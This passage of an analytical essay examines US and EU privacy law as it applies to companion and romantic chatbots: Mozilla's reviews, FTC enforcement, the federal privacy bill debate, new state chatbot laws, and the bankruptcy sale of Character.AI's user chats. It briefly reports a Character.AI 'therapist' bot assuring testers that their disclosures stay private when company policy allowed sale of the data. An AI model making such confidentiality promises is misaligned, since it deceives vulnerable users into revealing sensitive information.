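A Reddit user asked Caltrider how anyone could know when a good app had turned bad. "It's really hard," Caltrider replied, because companies "often count on users not reading privacy policies" and can pass on people's data when the company is sold. Caltrider suggested setting a calendar reminder to delete data every couple of months. They called it "dumb" that this job fell to consumers, but accepted it as the way things are. Caltrider conceded that regularly checking privacy policies was "hard and nerdy" and that most people wouldn't do it.

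Regular deletion is even harder for someone with a companion chatbot, because wiping its history may mean losing months of shared conversations, whereas the owner of a robot vacuum loses very little by wiping its data. Azam and colleagues found that Reddit users struggled to delete their data, leave an app or move to another one, and had to do much of the work of protecting their privacy themselves.

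A fair reply is that adults can decide for themselves whether companionship is worth the loss of privacy, and that some of these steps do reduce the risk. But once a user has sent a message, almost every remaining protection depends on what the company does with it. Even a careful user can't check whether Luka has deleted a memory, and couldn't have learned about Clarity from ChatOn's policy.

Legal duties could protect users in ways this advice can't. If a company had to ask users' permission before training on their conversations, people who never open the settings menu would have the same protection as people who do. A regulator with the power to inspect a company's records could check whether the company had deleted what it promised to.

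## Privacy law and enforcement by regulators

US law often doesn't protect what people reveal about their health, although many assume it does. Caltrider explained why when she and Rykov took questions on Reddit in 2023. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers what a patient tells a doctor, but it may not apply when someone confides in a chatbot or an app's support coach, because neither counts as a medical professional. The law also doesn't cover answers to an app's sign-up questionnaire or records of how someone uses the app, which Caltrider called "fair game".

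Whether HIPAA covers health information depends on who holds it, however sensitive it is. The law binds health care providers, insurers and certain others. A chatbot may come under it if one of these organisations uses the chatbot to process patients' health information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Wysa's staff said in the Reddit session that if a clinician refers a patient to Wysa, some of the patient's activity in the app enters the medical record, and HIPAA covers it. Someone who downloads Wysa on their own doesn't get that protection, and neither does a Replika user who mentions having epilepsy.

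### Holding companies to their promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against a company not covered by HIPAA if the company misleads its users. In March 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to settle FTC allegations that it had shared users' sensitive data with third parties after promising to keep it private. In response, Ashley Boyd, the Mozilla Foundation's head of global advocacy, said she hoped the case would be "just the first step".

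In a signed answer on Reddit, Caltrider said the FTC was "really stepping up recently" and named its cases against GoodRx, BetterHelp, Premom and Amazon. Another answer from Mozilla's account, this one unsigned, described the BetterHelp case as the federal development that "probably made me the happiest", though its writer added, "I'm not a policy person".

This kind of enforcement works best when a company has made a clear promise. If a company discloses anywhere in its privacy policy that it shares data, the FTC will find it harder to show deception, even if hardly anyone reads the policy. Companies therefore have good reason to write the broad, vague policies that Mozilla's researchers kept finding. The FTC can also pursue unfair practices, even if the company broke no promise. But in a September 2023 article for the Mozilla Foundation, Caltrider, Reem Suleiman, Rykov and MacDonald pointed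 out that the FTC Act is a general-purpose law that Congress didn't design for privacy violations.

### From a car guide to the FTC

Mozilla's work on cars is the clearest example of a consumer review reaching a regulator. In September 2023, Caltrider's team gave warning labels to all 25 car brands it reviewed. The carmakers mostly ignored the team's questions, but more than 42,000 people signed a Mozilla petition against the carmakers' data collection. That November, Mozilla wrote to the FTC and the Department of Transportation.

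Around the start of December, Senator Edward Markey sent questions to 14 carmakers, citing Mozilla's research. Markey asked what each sensor collected and why, and whether the companies had given drivers' data to the police. Caltrider called this "exactly the action from lawmakers and regulators we need" in an article for the Mozilla Foundation, and was "pretty sure" the companies would have to answer a senator.

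The carmakers replied, but Markey said they mostly "sidestepped" his questions. In February 2024 he published the replies and urged the FTC to investigate, again citing Mozilla, as well as reporting by The New York Times. On May 14 the FTC warned carmakers about unlawful collection and use of sensitive data (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). It told them to take note of three recent cases against other companies that had shared sensitive data, or used it to make decisions, without consumers' consent.

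That warning came about eight months after the guide. Mozilla clearly influenced Markey, who cited its work, and Markey's letter may have influenced the FTC. Mozilla's link to later enforcement is weaker. In May 2026, CleanTechnica reported that General Motors had paid California $12.75 million in civil penalties for selling data on hundreds of thousands of drivers, allegedly without their consent. California's attorney general might well have brought that case without Mozilla's guide. The attorney general alleged that GM had made $20 million from the sales, so the penalty was less than two-thirds of the alleged revenue, which is a weak deterrent unless GM also has to stop the sales.

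### The call for a federal privacy law

When journalists asked carmakers about Mozilla's findings, the companies often replied that they were following the law. In a joint article about cars, Caltrider, Suleiman, Rykov and MacDonald agreed that this was "mostly right" and thought it was part of the problem. They wrote that "we need to pass a privacy law at the federal level" and strengthen state laws in the meantime. Speaking individually about companion chatbots, Caltrider has asked for transparency and user control without backing a particular bill.

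Mozilla made the call a campaign in 2024, under the name Privacy for All. In its unsigned announcement, the Mozilla Foundation set out ten principles. Several would directly change how a romantic chatbot company operates:

- The company would have to practise data minimization.
- It would share data with third parties only with the user's "affirmative consent".
- It would give health and other sensitive data extra protection.
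- It would have to avoid deceptive designs such as pre-ticked boxes.

The other principles cover transparency about data and AI, rights to access and delete data, data brokers, discrimination, and browser signals that let people opt out everywhere at once. The limits on sharing go further than Caltrider's 2023 request, which was only about targeted advertising.

The campaign focused on the United States because so many large AI companies are based there and federal protection is weak. Mozilla also argued that "data privacy is AI policy", since companies build AI from personal data and regulators can't investigate opaque systems. This is only partly right for companion chatbots. Limits on data would restrict what a company can learn about a lonely user and how it can use that knowledge. But a chatbot could encourage someone to harm themselves while its maker followed all ten principles, so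 addressing Caltrider's worry about manipulation requires other rules as well.

Mozilla made this argument to the Senate in July 2024. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Udbhav Tiwari, Mozilla's director of global product policy, testified that people should be able to consent before companies train AI on their data and to withdraw that consent at any time.

Congress was then considering the American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan draft that included data minimization. Mozilla's *Work Gets Underway on a New Federal Privacy Proposal* (2024) welcomed the draft. Mozilla later regretted that the House had removed civil rights protections. The bill never became law, and Mozilla began looking for ways to support state protections until Congress was ready to try again.

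### The case against data minimization

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, also wanted a federal law but thought the American Privacy Rights Act would do a lot of damage. Johnson (2024), in *How to Improve the American Privacy Rights Act*, argued that companies often can't tell in advance which data will prove valuable. If they can't collect or reuse it, they may miss useful products, and the public may miss benefits such as health research. A companion chatbot developer, for example, might need thousands of old conversations to discover which patterns come before a suicidal crisis, and nobody could have listed those patterns when the conversations took place.

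Johnson's other main objection to the federal bill was the uncertainty it would create. Virginia's law lets a company collect data that is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, but under the federal bill a regulator could decide that the same collection wasn't "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to providing the product. Johnson expected hostile regulators to second-guess companies and preferred to give consumers control over their data.

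The bill's many exceptions weaken the innovation argument. As Johnson acknowledged, companies could have used de-identified data to develop products and carried out internal research to improve them. The bill also had an exception for scientific research. Much of the work on predicting crises would probably have been legal. The exception for de-identified data looks too generous for companion chatbots, whose users may be recognisable without a name.

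The uncertainty is a more serious problem. In *Data Minimization's Substantive Turn*, a paper for the Future of Privacy Forum, Francis (2025) found no settled answer to what is "necessary" for a product, and noted that a strict rule can take the decision away from people who would happily agree to share their data. But the alternative, found in 14 of the 19 state privacy laws Francis examined, lets companies collect data if they adequately disclose the purpose, with consent required for sensitive data and unrelated new uses. Critics see this as notice and choice written into law. A chatbot company could satisfy much of it by describing its practices in a policy that users don't read.

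A general duty to collect only necessary data is vague, and lawmakers can avoid some of that vagueness by banning particular uses. A ban on using intimate chats for advertising, for example, would be easier to follow. Lawmakers could also require companies to get users' opt-in consent before using their chats for training.

Johnson also warned that if people could opt out of targeted advertising everywhere at once, free services would show more ads or start charging. That may be true of news sites and games, but it is less convincing for romantic chatbots, since Genesia AI and Romantic AI charged subscriptions and still contacted marketing companies.

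ITIF and Mozilla both dislike the patchwork of state privacy laws, but they disagree most about whether a federal law should override them. Johnson wanted the federal law to replace state privacy laws completely, while Mozilla feared that industry would use a weak federal law to override stronger state ones. Mozilla's fear is reasonable, since a weak national law could leave Californians with less protection than they have now. Johnson also wanted to stop individuals from suing, because litigation is expensive and the FTC and state officials can enforce the law. Lawsuits are indeed expensive, but without them people would have to wait for regulators to pursue the right company.

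### Would chatbot laws take away something useful?

ITIF made a separate case against strict rules for companion chatbots in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*. The think tank argued that these chatbots can help people explore sides of themselves they hide from others, work through their emotions or find support at three in the morning. It criticised a Minnesota bill to ban recreational chatbots for minors because children could get around the ban, and those who didn't would lose the chatbots' benefits. It also objected to a North Carolina proposal for a "duty of loyalty" to users, arguing that companies unsure what the duty meant might restrict their chatbots for everyone to avoid being sued.

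Writing for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* and recommended transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards instead. Ambrose's concerns about bans and vague duties are reasonable, but they are weak objections to Caltrider's requests, because a companion can be just as comforting if its maker can't share the conversation with advertisers.

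Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, took almost the opposite view from ITIF. They favoured a broad duty of care because rules aimed at specific harms don't deal with the power companies gain by controlling people's relationships. Unlike a list of banned practices, a broad duty could cover manipulative tactics that lawmakers haven't thought of. But it would bring back the uncertainty ITIF complains about, at least until courts had decided some cases. For data, where harmful uses are easier to name, specific rules seem better.

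### What the law covers in December 2026

States have moved quickly on chatbots, but mostly on safety. The table covers the main chatbot laws and, for comparison, Maryland's general privacy law.

| Law | Main requirements | Direct limits on using adults' chats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | AI disclosure, suicide protocols, protection of minors | None |
| New York's companion law | AI disclosure, suicide protocols | None |
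| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | AI disclosure, limits on manipulating minors | None |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Safety duties that users can enforce in court | None |
| Utah HB 452, mental health chatbots only | AI disclosure, safety testing | No selling or sharing of users' messages or identifiable health data |
| Maryland's privacy law | Applies to many kinds of business | Data collection tied to the product the user requested |

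Washington's law comes closest to addressing Caltrider's concern about manipulation. It restricts chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors or asking them for gifts and purchases to keep the relationship going. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, noted that people can sue under the Washington and Oregon laws, and that Oregon's law sets damages in advance. California also allows private lawsuits. These laws give users more power than a bad review does, but mainly over safety failures.

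Labels telling users that a chatbot is AI do little for privacy. A Replika user already knows that Replika is software, and being told again doesn't stop its maker, Luka, from keeping the conversation. The Congressional Research Service warned that users may start ignoring such labels, and cited research suggesting that constant reminders could harm vulnerable people.

Utah's law is much closer to what Caltrider wants, but it probably doesn't cover a romantic chatbot unless its maker offers it for mental health. General privacy laws fill some of the gap. California's limits how companies collect, use, keep and share personal information, and Francis describes its test as what consumers would reasonably expect. Few users of a romantic chatbot would expect a company to use their confessions to sell them things, so the test could be useful if California enforces it against these companies.

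The United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law in August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Members of Congress had introduced two general privacy bills, and the Youth AI Privacy Act would stop companies from training chatbots on minors' personal data. A House committee had approved a package that included the SAFE BOTs Act, which covers AI disclosure, mental health safeguards and a break after three hours of continuous use. The chatbot bills that restrict data tend to protect minors, but adults also use the romantic apps that Mozilla reviewed.

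### Regulators still have to act

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, process users' messages and protect children. The companies can't evade these orders as easily as carmakers evaded Markey's letter. But the FTC used a power meant for broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, and it sent no orders to the makers of the 11 romantic chatbots Mozilla reviewed. Almost a year later, the Congressional Research Service described the inquiry without reporting any outcome.

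The FTC opened another investigation in summer 2026 into whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had broken the FTC Act. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026), drawing on CBS and ABC reports, noted that the agency hadn't described the conduct it was examining. The investigation could lead to penalties, but it isn't clear that privacy is a major part of it.

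Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, gives people rights that many Americans lack, including a right to have their data deleted. But speaking to the BBC about cars in 2026, Caltrider said Europeans "are still beholden to privacy policies" and have to count on companies following the rules and regulators enforcing them, which is "not always happening". She and her colleagues had already written in 2023 that regulators weren't using the GDPR to its full potential.

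Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reported that Italy fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million under the GDPR, partly over its age checks. The fine shows that regulators can apply the GDPR to a romantic chatbot, but one case is not enough to judge how well they supervise the rest of the market.

### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

In 2023, Caltrider raised the risk that a company sale poses to users' personal data. Character.AI's sale is now a test of how much US law protects that data. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including users' conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to state attorneys general, the company held the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them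 belonging to minors.

Some users had good reason to think their chats were private. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that a Character.AI "therapist" told consumer groups testing it that anything they shared "stays just between you and me". But the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal data in a sale. HIPAA or professional rules would usually require a human therapist to keep such a promise. It is less clear whether a chatbot's invented promise binds the company that runs it, although the FTC or a court could reasonably treat the promise as deceptive.

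The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it in July, while already looking for a buyer. Smalley reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) that the office wanted an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The court agreed to appoint one, according to North Carolina's attorney general, whose statement appears in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general also objected to the sale.

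Pressure from officials may have helped keep children's data out of the sale of Character.AI. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said on December 2 that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, would not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. This protects children only if Character.AI knows how old they are. The buyer would receive adults' chat histories so that those users could keep using the service, and the company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, had reported that the buyer's original offer depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users for consent again.

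Continuity is a fair argument, since many users would hate to lose a companion they had talked to for years. But the company could ask them before handing over the conversations, as Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested to Smalley. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Even the American Privacy Rights Act might not have given these users a say, because its data minimization rule had an exception for transferring assets in a merger or acquisition.
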